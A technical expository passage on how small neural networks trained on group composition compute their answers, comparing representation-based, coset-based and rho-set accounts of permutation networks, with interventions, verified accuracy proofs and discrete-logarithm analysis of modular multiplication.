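and each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units are enough. Chughtai and colleagues found units of exactly this form. They expected the network to multiply the 4 × 4 matrices in a similar way, but they didn't derive how, and this is the step that Stander and colleagues went on to reject.

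### Which representations a network learns

In their 2023 paper, Chughtai and colleagues tested the universality hypothesis, that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. In its strong form, the same features and circuits appear in every network. In its weak form, networks share only general principles. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that the evidence supported only the weak form. All the networks seemed to use group composition via representations, but different networks used different representations.

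Networks differed in how many representations they used as much as in which ones. For addition modulo 113, the fully connected networks used 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers used three or four. Among 50 fully connected networks trained on S₅, most used two representations, typically the sign and the standard. Fewer used standard-sign or either of the two five-dimensional representations, and none used the six-dimensional one. Networks generally learned the sign first. The network analysed in detail learned it around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The sign is easy to learn but can't solve the task alone, because parity only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60.

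Dimension alone doesn't explain which representations networks learn, though Chughtai and colleagues had expected low-dimensional ones to be more common. Networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although both have dimension 4 and standard-sign performs better for the same total weight size. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later linked this difference to circuit size. By its account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 hidden units for the standard representation and 100 for standard-sign. Nobody can yet predict what a given seed will produce, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

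The evidence that every network used the same algorithm is weaker than the evidence that their representations differ. In the four S₅ networks compared, characters explained 39%, 60%, 59% and 85% of the variance in the logits, with the 85% coming from the network that the researchers had analysed in detail. They attribute the unexplained variance to ReLU units, which can only approximate multiplication and add other terms to the logits. That may be right, but the explanation depends on the multiplication step, the one part of the algorithm they had not worked out.

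### Neurons that test for cosets

Stander and colleagues started with the same Fourier analysis but changed their minds after looking at the raw values of single neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron responds to parity. The left permutation contributes 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the right permutation contributes the opposite. If both have the same parity, the two values cancel. If the left one is even and the right one odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron fires. If the left one is odd and the right one even, they add up to −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore fires for only half of the odd products, and a second neuron with all signs reversed fires for the other half. The two teams agree on parity, because these two neurons together produce the |s − t| term in the formula above.

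The disagreement begins with neurons such as the one that Stander and colleagues associate with H₁ and H₅. H₁ is the subgroup of 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place, and H₅ is the same for object 5. Suppose that the left permutation acts first and sends 1 to position j, and that the right permutation then sends whatever is in position i to position 5. The neuron adds these values:

| j or i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
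|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if the left permutation sends 1 to j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if the right permutation sends i to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when i = j, or equivalently, when the product sends 1 to 5. (If the right permutation acts first, the same neuron tests whether the product sends 5 to 1.) With j = 2 and i = 4, for example, the sum is 4, so the neuron fires, and the product can't send 1 to 5.

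With j = 4 and i = 2, the sum is −4 and the neuron outputs 0, even though the product doesn't send 1 to 5 in this case either. As with parity, a second neuron with reversed signs is active here, and together the two compute |2(i − j)|.

The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset, so the pair of neurons detects when the product lies outside it, and the output weights favour the answers outside it. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and every permutation belongs to a different set of five. A network with neurons for all 25 can therefore identify the product without multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

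### Measuring coset concentration

To find out how many neurons behave like this, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of a function f for a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = [Σ Var(f on gH)] / Var(f),

where the sum runs over all the cosets gH. Here f is a neuron's left or right value before the ReLU step, as a function of the 120 permutations. If f has a single value on each coset, C_H(f) is 0.

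The numerator is a sum, not an average, so the measure is strict for subgroups with many cosets. One neuron in the paper, which settled on a subgroup with six cosets, had a concentration of 2.96 at step 100,000 and below 10⁻⁵ at step 130,000. The paper takes any value of 1 or more to mean that the cosets explain nothing. But with six cosets, a value of 2.96 means that the variance within a coset averaged about half the total, so the structure had already begun to form.

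S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all for every neuron. Across all the S₅ and S₆ networks, over 99.2% of neurons had a concentration below 1 for some subgroup, and most were below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons with concentrations of 1 or above left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. Because this ablation removes so few neurons, it mainly shows that those neurons are dispensable. Stricter cut-offs are more informative. At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still scored 100%, although accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

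Chughtai and colleagues had come close to the same finding. When they plotted their network's embeddings in two dimensions, the permutations formed clusters that were cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They doubted the clusters meant anything, because the subgroup differed from run to run and the plotting method involves randomness.

### Why Fourier analysis fits both accounts

The same weights can look like representation matrices to one team and like cosets to another because a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H can contain only certain representations.

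The function that is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere has a Fourier component at ρ equal to the sum of the matrices ρ(h) over all h in H. Multiplying this sum by the matrix of any element of H only reorders the terms, so H fixes every vector that the sum produces. If H fixes no vector in ρ except zero, the component is zero. The component at ρ is then also zero for the function's shifted copies on the other cosets, and so for every function that is constant on cosets of H.

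These are the possibilities for five kinds of subgroup of S₅:

| Subgroup | Cosets | Representations that can appear |
|---|---|---|
| All even permutations | 2 | trivial, sign |
| All permutations that leave one object in place | 5 | trivial, standard |
| A 20-element subgroup called F₂₀ | 6 | trivial, one of dimension 5 |
| Even permutations that leave one object in place | 10 | trivial, sign, standard, standard-sign |
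| The ten symmetries of a pentagon | 12 | trivial, sign, both of dimension 5 |

A neuron that depends only on where object 1 goes therefore appears in a Fourier analysis as the standard representation, apart from a possible constant. In the H₁/H₅ neuron, the left value is a weighted sum of five entries in the matrix that permutes five coordinates, with weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. These weights add up to zero, so the constant vanishes, and the neuron can be correctly described either in terms of cosets or as belonging entirely to the standard representation.

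The logits are just as ambiguous. The standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. For abc⁻¹, that number is how many objects ab and c send to the same position. A network that only counted the cosets shared by ab and c would give the correct answer a score of 5 and an answer that differs by one swap a score of 3. Subtracting 1 from every score would give the standard character. Stander and colleagues use a more general form of this argument to explain why characters correlate with the logits.

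Their argument extends to the recovered matrices. The 25 facts of the form "ab sends i to j" are the entries of a 5 × 5 matrix for ab, and a linear map turns that matrix into the standard one. The researchers had also first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab), where the fit must be almost perfect as long as all 16 directions are present. The tiny error therefore shows that the hidden layer contains this information, but not that the network computed it by multiplying matrices. The ablations don't show this either, because removing the standard part of ρ(ab) also removes the information about where the product sends each object.

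Evidence of subgroups can be ambiguous too. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, can sometimes detect whether elements belong to a subgroup. A probe could also do this in a network that multiplied matrices, because membership in a subgroup such as H₁ is one entry of the coordinate-shuffling matrix.

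Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign, and no look-up table of matrices. Whether the network has such a table depends partly on what counts as one, since a linear map can extract the standard matrices from weights that contain all 16 directions. But Chughtai and colleagues needed to show that the network uses these numbers as matrices, and they tested only which subspace the weights lie in.

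### Interventions that cannot decide

Stander and colleagues became confident in their own account only after causal interventions on the 128 S₅ networks. Wu and colleagues later ran the same interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so those networks can't be using cosets.

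| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 1% | 3.85% |
| Sign of the left values reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of the left and right values both reversed | 100% | 99.69% |
| ReLU replaced by the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean 0 added | 97.8% | 76.9% |
| Noise with mean 1 added | 88% | 49.8% |
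| Noise with mean −1 added | 98% | 83.2% |

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The networks that add modulo 53 had trained for fewer steps and were more fragile, but every intervention affected them in the same direction.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the average loss of the S₅ networks from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, and Stander and colleagues argued that group composition via representations doesn't predict this. But ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2. If the x/2 parts cancel when the output weights add up the units, the replacement just doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of a network that is already right. Reversing both signs then changes nothing, because |x| stays the same. Both experiments therefore test whether the linear half of ReLU cancels, which can happen with or without cosets. It also cancels in the four-unit circuit that multiplies signs.

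Swapping the embeddings doesn't decide between the two accounts either. The order of multiplication matters in S₅, so any mechanism that multiplies correctly should fail after the swap. These interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, which counts in its favor, but they give no reason to prefer it to the representation account.

The latest causal evidence comes from *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), which used the same S₅ setup. The researchers forced the embeddings and output weights to stay within the 16 dimensions of a single four-dimensional representation. The median network then generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training data. Networks restricted to the sign representation could get at most one pair in 60 right, a ceiling the researchers had calculated in advance. Without restrictions, the median network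 ended with 90.5% of its embeddings in the space of one of the two four-dimensional representations.

This is strong evidence that the representation matters and isn't just a by-product. But it doesn't distinguish between matrices and cosets, because everything an H₁/H₅ neuron needs lies within the same 16 dimensions.

### Where the accounts come apart

The best evidence for cosets is that thousands of neurons take just five or six distinct values. Group composition via representations allows a neuron to use any weighted sum of the matrix entries, and most such sums are not constant on cosets. The standard character, for example, reaches its maximum only at the identity. If networks learned arbitrary sums of this kind, there would be no reason for the values to be so concentrated.

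The output weights provide some further support for the coset account. Stander and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between the output weights of neurons that test for the same coset. The average was −0.002 for neurons whose subgroups are only related, as H₁ and H₂ are, which is about the same as for random pairs. They take this second figure as evidence that the representation doesn't organise the circuit. But different entries of an irreducible representation's matrices are uncorrelated over the group, so neurons that write to different entries would also give a figure near zero. The correlation of 0.81 is harder to explain without cosets.

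Stander and colleagues' argument from the number of subgroups also raises a problem for the coset account. S₅ has 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations, so the two accounts can't be equivalent. As the table of subgroups shows, a function constant on the cosets of the pentagon group can mix both five-dimensional representations, but the neurons that use this subgroup concentrate on just one, which varies between runs. Stander and colleagues regard these neurons as identical in behaviour and the representation as incidental. However, they acknowledge that they cannot explain why neurons always pick one representation, which the coset account doesn't require. They suggest that the cause may be the pressure towards a large margin that Morwani and colleagues described.

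*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* has since proved a result close to the missing one, for networks that use squaring and train on the complete table. Under a simplified model of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. For a group like S₅, the neuron's values also take the form uᵀρ(g)v, with fixed vectors u and v. The theorem doesn't show that these values are constant on cosets, however. They are constant on the cosets of a subgroup if that subgroup leaves v unchanged, as H₁ does with the direction for object 1, but a typical v has no such subgroup.

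The coset account also has to name different subgroups for different groups. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) works through the case of A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects. The number of independent directions that a subgroup leaves unmoved equals the average of the character over its elements. For the 12 permutations that leave one object in place, this gives

(4 + 3·0 + 8·1)/12 = 1 in the four-dimensional representation,

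(3 + 3·(−1) + 8·0)/12 = 0 in a three-dimensional one.

Neurons that check where one object goes therefore cannot use the three-dimensional representations. Yet two of the four A₅ transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained used only these representations. If those networks rely on cosets, the cosets must belong to other subgroups. The rotations about a single axis are natural candidates, since A₅ is the rotation group of an icosahedron, but Stander and colleagues tested only S₅ and S₆.

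The neurons in the S₅ networks thus have both properties, and neither account predicts both. Wu and colleagues, who built a third account on this overlap, also point out that the two earlier ones leave much of the computation unexplained. The representation account treats the ReLU layer's matrix multiplication as a black box. The coset account requires a neuron's left and right values to cancel on a certain coset, but many choices of values would do that, including some that also nearly cancel elsewhere and so make the neuron useless. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified, except that they should be lower on the coset than off it. Both teams could describe a single neuron well but could not show how 128 neurons together rank the right permutation above the other 119.

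## A third account of permutation networks, checked by proof

Wu and colleagues trained the same fully connected design on S₅ to find out how its neurons work together. They found that neurons using the same representation share a small set of vectors, which the representation only rearranges. From this they derived a formula for the scores and used it to prove that particular networks are accurate.

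### Vectors that a representation only rearranges

Wu and colleagues define a ρ-set as a finite set of vectors that every matrix of the representation ρ permutes. For example, each of the six matrices in the two-dimensional representation of S₃ permutes the three vectors that point to the corners of the equilateral triangle.

The standard representation of S₅ has a similar set in four dimensions. The 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates permute the five coordinate vectors. Removing the part of each vector that lies along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves five vectors in four-dimensional space, evenly spaced on a sphere. The angle between any two is about 104.5 degrees, and when scaled to length 1 they have inner product −1/4. A permutation that sends object 2 to position 5 sends the second vector to the fifth.

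Sets of this kind appear in trained weights. The weights of a network trained on S₄, the permutations of four objects, contained the corners of a tetrahedron, and those of a network trained on A₅ contained the corners of an icosahedron.

### The circuit formula

Wu and colleagues use x and y for the two inputs, z for a candidate answer, and a and b for vectors. They first wrote each neuron's left, right and output weights as combinations of the entries of ρ, which gives three coefficient matrices per neuron. The output matrix was close to a positive multiple of the product of the other two. They had guessed this relation from modular addition, where a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases.

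Each matrix also had rank one, so two vectors describe it completely. One of these vectors, a, was the same on the left and right and in all neurons using that representation. The other vectors formed tight clusters, and the representation permuted the cluster centres.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that each neuron has a single representation, and the same theorem covers the relation between the three matrices and the fact that they have rank one. The theorem treats each neuron separately, so it does not explain why neurons share the vector a or why their other vectors form a ρ-set.

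In the finished description, a neuron has two vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set and these weights, up to scale:

left weight for x: bᵀρ(x)a

right weight for y: −aᵀρ(y)b′

output weight for z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

Every ordered pair (b, b′) has its own neuron, which makes 25 neurons for five vectors. (If several neurons share a pair, their combined strength is the same as for every other pair.) Adding them up gives the score of z:

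f(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′), summed over all pairs (b, b′).

The matrices of ρ preserve lengths and angles, so bᵀρ(x)a equals the inner product of a with ρ(x⁻¹)b. Now write u for ρ(x⁻¹)b and v for ρ(y)b′. Since ρ only rearranges the set, u and v run through the same five vectors as b and b′ do, just in another order. The sum becomes

f(z) = −Σ uᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v · ReLU(aᵀu − aᵀv), summed over all pairs (u, v).

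The inputs and the candidate answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 scores, assigned to different answers.

### Why the correct answer wins

For the five evenly spaced vectors, uᵀρ(g)v is 1 if g takes v to u and −1/4 if it doesn't. The minus sign in front of the sum turns each 1 into a penalty. For the correct answer, g is the identity, so the 1s occur only in pairs with u = v, where the ReLU factor is zero. For a wrong answer, g moves some of the vectors, and the answer's score drops whenever g takes one vector to another that has a larger inner product with a.

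In the H₁/H₅ neuron described earlier, for example, the left values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the inner products of a with the five vectors, and the right values are their negatives. A full circuit of 25 neurons with these values gives the following scores.

| Effect of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ on the five vectors | Score of z |
|---|---|
| None (z is correct) | 10 |
| Swaps the vectors with values 4 and 2 | 7.5 |
| Swaps the vectors with values 4 and −4 | 0 |
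| Swaps 4 with −4, and 2 with −2 | −5 |

No wrong answer scores above 7.5. Wu and colleagues prove that for the standard representation, no answer can score higher than the correct one, whatever a is.

The second and third rows are both single swaps, so they have the same character, yet their scores differ by 7.5. This probably helps explain why characters left so much of the variance unexplained in the S₅ networks that Chughtai and colleagues compared.

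The two neurons that produce |s − t| are enough for parity, because st = 1 − |s − t|. The 1 comes from the output bias, a fixed number added to each answer's score. The coset account leaves out the bias, although the networks it describes have one.

### What the earlier accounts had right

Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron uses only one representation, and Stander and colleagues were right that its values are constant on cosets. The ρ-set explains the second property, because all permutations in a coset of H₁ have the same effect on the first vector. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it has the form aᵀρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and some element other than the identity fixes b. So for one neuron's left weights alone, the third account is equivalent to the two older ones combined.

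This account adds relations between the weights. No neuron in the ρ-set circuit holds the product matrix that the representation account requires, but the scores are still a linear function of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). Up to scale, each neuron's output weights are −1 on its coset and 1/4 everywhere else, whereas the coset account left them almost unconstrained.

The size of the ρ-set also determines the circuit sizes that Wu and colleagues linked to how often networks learn each representation.

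| Representation of S₅ | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| The other of dimension 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

This order matches how often the representations appeared in the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained. Those networks had 128 hidden units, too few for the last two circuits. Some networks still used the second five-dimensional representation, so they must have computed with an incomplete circuit or in some other way.

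Set size probably isn't the whole explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* found that higher-dimensional representations were more common in wide networks trained on S₄ with squaring units, apparently because random starting weights contain more of them. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. The number of neurons a circuit needs may matter mainly when neurons are scarce.

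### Building the proof

To test their description, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof, the kind of accuracy guarantee that Gross and colleagues had introduced. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that receives the network's weights and a label for every neuron, giving its representation and vectors. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It checks that the labelled vectors form ρ-sets, that a is constant and that all pairs have equal strength. It then builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
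2. It computes the idealised network's margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. The scores are the same for every input pair apart from their order, so a single run is enough.
3. For each input pair, it computes an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin. The limit depends on how far the two networks' weights differ and on how active the hidden units are, so the verifier doesn't need to compute the real network's 120 scores.
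4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. On these the real network must be right, and their share of all 14,400 pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the margin is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 8, the correct answer still wins by at least 2. If the reduction could be as large as 12, the verifier doesn't count the pair, even though the network may well get it right.

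As in other compact proofs, wrong labels weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The labelling is the weakest part of the procedure because it relies on fragile clustering. Wu and colleagues ran the clustering several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee, which is legitimate here because every guarantee is valid. The reported running time excludes this search for labels.

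### Guarantees for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and the ρ-set verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force, which tries every input, took 2.20 seconds. The speed advantage should grow with the size of the group, because the verifier's time increases with the square of the number of elements and the time for brute force increases with the cube.

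The average guarantee over all 100 networks was only 50.4%, because most networks got either nearly 100% or nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks departed from the ρ-set description. (The number of strong guarantees was also 45, by coincidence.) The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for the whole 50.4%, so the 45 exceptions contributed practically nothing. About ten networks therefore fitted the description on inspection but got a guarantee below 95%.

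Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the coset account, they built a second verifier that averages each neuron's weights over the cosets named in its label and assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. The resulting idealised networks had a positive margin, but the bound on their difference from the real networks was always larger than that margin, so the guarantee was 0% every time. Training networks without an output bias, to suit the coset account better, didn't help.

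This failure is weaker evidence than the success of the ρ-set verifier, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A better verifier based on cosets might give a positive guarantee, but it would need facts about the weights that the coset account doesn't include, and the most obvious ones to add are those in the ρ-set formula.

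### The networks that did not fit

The 45 exceptions departed from the account in two ways. In some networks, the vector a varied between neurons, though it always lay in one plane. The change of variables from b and b′ to u and v then no longer removes the inputs from the ReLU step, so the scores can vary between input pairs. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the rest, which suggests that training settled on a poorer solution.

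In others, some pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as the ReLU layers that Yip and colleagues studied approximate an integral. Networks departed from the description more often on other groups, with 48% doing so on S₄ and 78% on A₅. Missing pairs were a particular problem where ρ-sets are large relative to the group. Doubling the hidden layer to 256 units and reducing weight decay for A₅ made little difference.

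All 100 S₅ networks have the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so a researcher who checked only for these properties would have concluded that every network was understood. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, and they say they discovered this gap by attempting a proof.

### Interventions compared with proofs

Networks that add modulo 53 responded to Stander and colleagues' interventions in the same direction as the S₅ networks. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. A tight guarantee from a proof, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the proof was poorly constructed. The running time of a proof also measures how much an explanation simplifies the network, which interventions don't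 measure.

This verdict is fair for the interventions in question, which all changed an entire layer at once, but more specific interventions could test more. The ρ-set formula predicts which answers should gain or lose score, and by how much, when a researcher removes the neurons for one pair (b, b′). A vaguer account would not predict the amounts. Wu and colleagues did replace trained weights with idealised ones, and this always lowered the loss in the networks that fitted the description, similar to the result for the transformer that adds modulo 113.

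### What the proof certifies

*Math for AI safety* distinguishes the theorem that the representation algorithm gives the right product from the empirical finding that networks trained on groups implement that algorithm. A compact proof is a third kind of result, a theorem about the weights of one trained network.

The proof directly certifies the network's behaviour, namely that it answers at least a given share of the 14,400 input pairs correctly, but not how confident the answers are. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the method to the loss and got no meaningful limits. They also ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

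The proof supports the explanation indirectly. If it guarantees an accuracy close to 100% with less computation than brute force, whatever the explanation omits must be too small to change more than a few answers. This is good evidence that the explanation is complete enough to account for the network's accuracy. A high share of explained variance is weaker evidence, because the unexplained variance could still decide some answers.

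Different descriptions of a network can have the same tight guarantee. For the standard representation, one can restate the whole idealised network in terms of cosets. Each neuron then compares where the two permutations send certain objects, using the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and has output weights of −1 and 1/4. The weights don't change, so the guarantee stays the same. The proof therefore can't show whether the network "really" uses representations or cosets, and for these neurons the two descriptions may be equivalent.

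### Two groups with the same character table

Other researchers have continued to look for an experiment that separates the two older accounts. *Irreducible representations versus cosets* (Stefanou, 2026) compares two groups with 104 elements each. The dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group has an identical character table but a different structure. It has only one subgroup with two elements, where the dihedral group has 53, and some of its two-dimensional representations are quaternionic, meaning that their characters are real but no choice of coordinates makes all their matrices real. Because the character tables are identical, any difference between networks trained on the two groups must come from structure that the table does not capture.

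Stefanou trained one-layer transformers on both groups with 38 seeds and compared the finished networks on the 27 seeds for which both generalised. For seven subgroups, Stefanou used linear probes to predict from each network's activations which coset the product belonged to. As a control, Stefanou measured how accurately the coset could be identified from only the representations that the network mainly used. On average, the probes were less accurate than the control, by 0.055 for the dihedral group and 0.044 for the dicyclic group. Wherever a probe reached 100%, the control did too.

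Stefanou concludes that the coset account gains no support beyond what the representations already provide. The control is sensible because without it a perfect probe would look like strong evidence for cosets. But the null result isn't evidence against cosets. The H₁/H₅ neuron tests for a coset and lies entirely within the standard representation, so a probe that found its coset would also do no better than such a control.

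The choice of subgroups is a further problem, because all seven are normal, meaning that their left and right cosets coincide. The probes therefore never tested the subgroups generated by a single reflection, which are not normal and account for most of the difference between the two groups. A ρ-set account would also suggest testing these subgroups, since a reflection fixes the vectors along its axis.

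A second measurement compared how well full representation matrices and characters alone explain the logits. The matrices explained an extra 7.4% of the variance for the dihedral group and 5.5% for the dicyclic group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Stefanou called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". With 105 matched seeds, Stefanou later found 6.3% and 3.8% respectively, a significant difference (p = 0.0019). The gap between the groups had hardly changed, so the original sample had been too small to detect it. Stefanou had expected the dicyclic group to have the larger value and has no explanation for why it was smaller.

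The two groups differed most clearly in training. In the original runs, networks trained on the dihedral group generalised for 35 of 38 seeds, after about 20,000 epochs on average. Those trained on the dicyclic group generalised for 29, after about 40,000 epochs, and six only memorised the training data. Neither account predicts this difference, because both describe only trained networks. In preliminary work on other groups, Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's coefficient matrices had a rank of about one for real representations but about four for quaternionic ones. This may help explain the delay, since neurons that must coordinate more directions could take longer to form. But in a few later runs, networks four times as wide generalised about as fast on the dicyclic group as on the dihedral group, so the delay may depend on limited width.

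Stefanou worked alone on one pair of groups and published the results on a forum, and no one else has replicated them. But Stefanou took unusual care with the measurements, testing them first on addition modulo 113 and on artificial data, and repeated the comparison on fully connected networks with six seeds per group, where the difference in training speed appeared again. That difference is the most dependable of the findings, at least for small networks, but it is weak evidence about which mechanism the networks use.

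In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues measure neurons directly in networks trained on dihedral groups, one of these families. They report that the inputs to the ReLU step concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets in fully connected networks. Stefanou's null result is compatible with this finding.

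## Modular multiplication and the choice of basis

The analyses so far rewrote a network's weights in terms of waves or entries of representation matrices. Such a set of building blocks is called a basis, and the researchers chose one that suited the task. In an unsuitable basis, the same weights can look like noise, as happened with networks that multiply modulo a prime.

### All frequencies at once

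In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. For addition, the ordinary Fourier transform of the embedding had a few frequencies with large amplitudes, as expected. For multiplication, all frequencies had about the same amplitude, and the cosines were much larger than the sines. They also tracked the share of sines and cosines that were more than half as large as the largest of the same type. This share fell during training on addition but stayed at 100% on multiplication, even as the network generalised.

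Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues hinted at a simpler explanation. They took a transformer that had learned addition, froze everything except its embeddings and final output matrix, and retrained those two parts on multiplication. The network learned to multiply, and the reverse experiment also worked. Freezing the embeddings learned for addition instead hindered multiplication. The researchers suggested that the two tasks need different representations of the numbers but might share an algorithm. They did not work out the algorithm for multiplication.

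### Logarithms modulo 7

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The number 3 is therefore a generator, and the exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, which matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponents add modulo 6 because 3⁶ = 1, so 4 × 5 = 3⁴ × 3⁵ = 3⁹ = 3³ = 6.

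For every prime p, the nonzero numbers modulo p are all powers of a single number, called a generator, so multiplying them is equivalent to adding their exponents modulo p − 1. This relabeling makes no difference to the networks described here, which receive each number as a one-hot vector and start from random weights. For them, multiplying the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113 is exactly the same learning problem as adding modulo 112. Any difference between the trained networks, beyond chance, must come from the order in which the researcher lists the numbers.

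A single wave in one ordering of the numbers can be spread evenly over all nonzero frequencies in another. When the nonzero numbers modulo 7 are in order of their logarithms, the fastest wave is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. In natural order, with a 0 for the number 0, the same values are 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and their ordinary Fourier transform has size √7 at all three nonzero frequencies. A classical result on Gauss sums extends this to every prime. If an embedding contains the cosine and sine of one logarithmic frequency at equal strength, the ordinary transform spreads them evenly over all nonzero frequencies.

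This accounts for the flat spectrum that Furuta and colleagues saw. The large cosines have two possible explanations. The logarithms of a and −a differ by (p − 1)/2, so a wave with an even logarithmic frequency has the same value at both numbers and, in natural order, is a sum of cosines alone. An unusual embedding for 0, which has no logarithm, would also add a cosine at every frequency.

### Weights for multiplication

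Researchers had the right coordinates early on. Gromov had shown in 2023 that a formula for the weights exists for any task of the form F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)) modulo p. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, worked out the version for multiplication. In their formula, a hidden unit's weight for the number a is proportional to

cos(2πk·log(a)/(p − 1) + φ),

with a frequency k and a phase φ. The weights for b and for the candidate answers have the same form, and one extra unit deals with 0. Apart from that unit, this is Gromov's addition formula with logarithms in place of the numbers.

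Doshi and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. After they reordered its weights by logarithm, the units were clearly periodic, as the formula predicts.

They proposed that networks generalise on a polynomial if it can be written as h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). This form covers multiplication because g₁ and g₂ can be logarithms and h the matching power. Their experiments supported the proposal, but they did not prove it. They could also combine their formulas for products and sums into larger networks that compute any polynomial modulo p, so a network can represent even the polynomials that standard networks fail to learn.

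### The Discrete-Log Clock

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, applied the same change of order to a transformer. The architecture and training settings follow Nanda and colleagues' work on addition modulo 113. Nguyen left out 0 and trained on 30% of the remaining 12,544 products. The network memorised the training set by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

Nguyen then analysed the finished network twice, with the numbers in natural order and in order of their logarithms to base 3.

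| Measure | Natural order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies over five times the median size | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally large and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. The contrast is large, and it does not depend on which generator Nguyen chose for the ordering, because a different generator would only renumber the frequencies.

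The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Only frequency 47 gives each of the 112 numbers its own point on the circle. Frequency 8 puts eight numbers on each of 14 points, and frequency 56 separates the numbers only by whether their logarithms are even or odd. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 therefore sort the numbers into exact cosets, as McCracken and colleagues often found with the composite modulus 66.

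Nguyen attributes the dense spectra in earlier research to the use of the wrong basis. This explains Furuta and colleagues' results but not those of Doshi and colleagues, who had already reordered their weights by discrete logarithm. Their spectra are dense because their formula uses all frequencies, as Gromov's does for addition.

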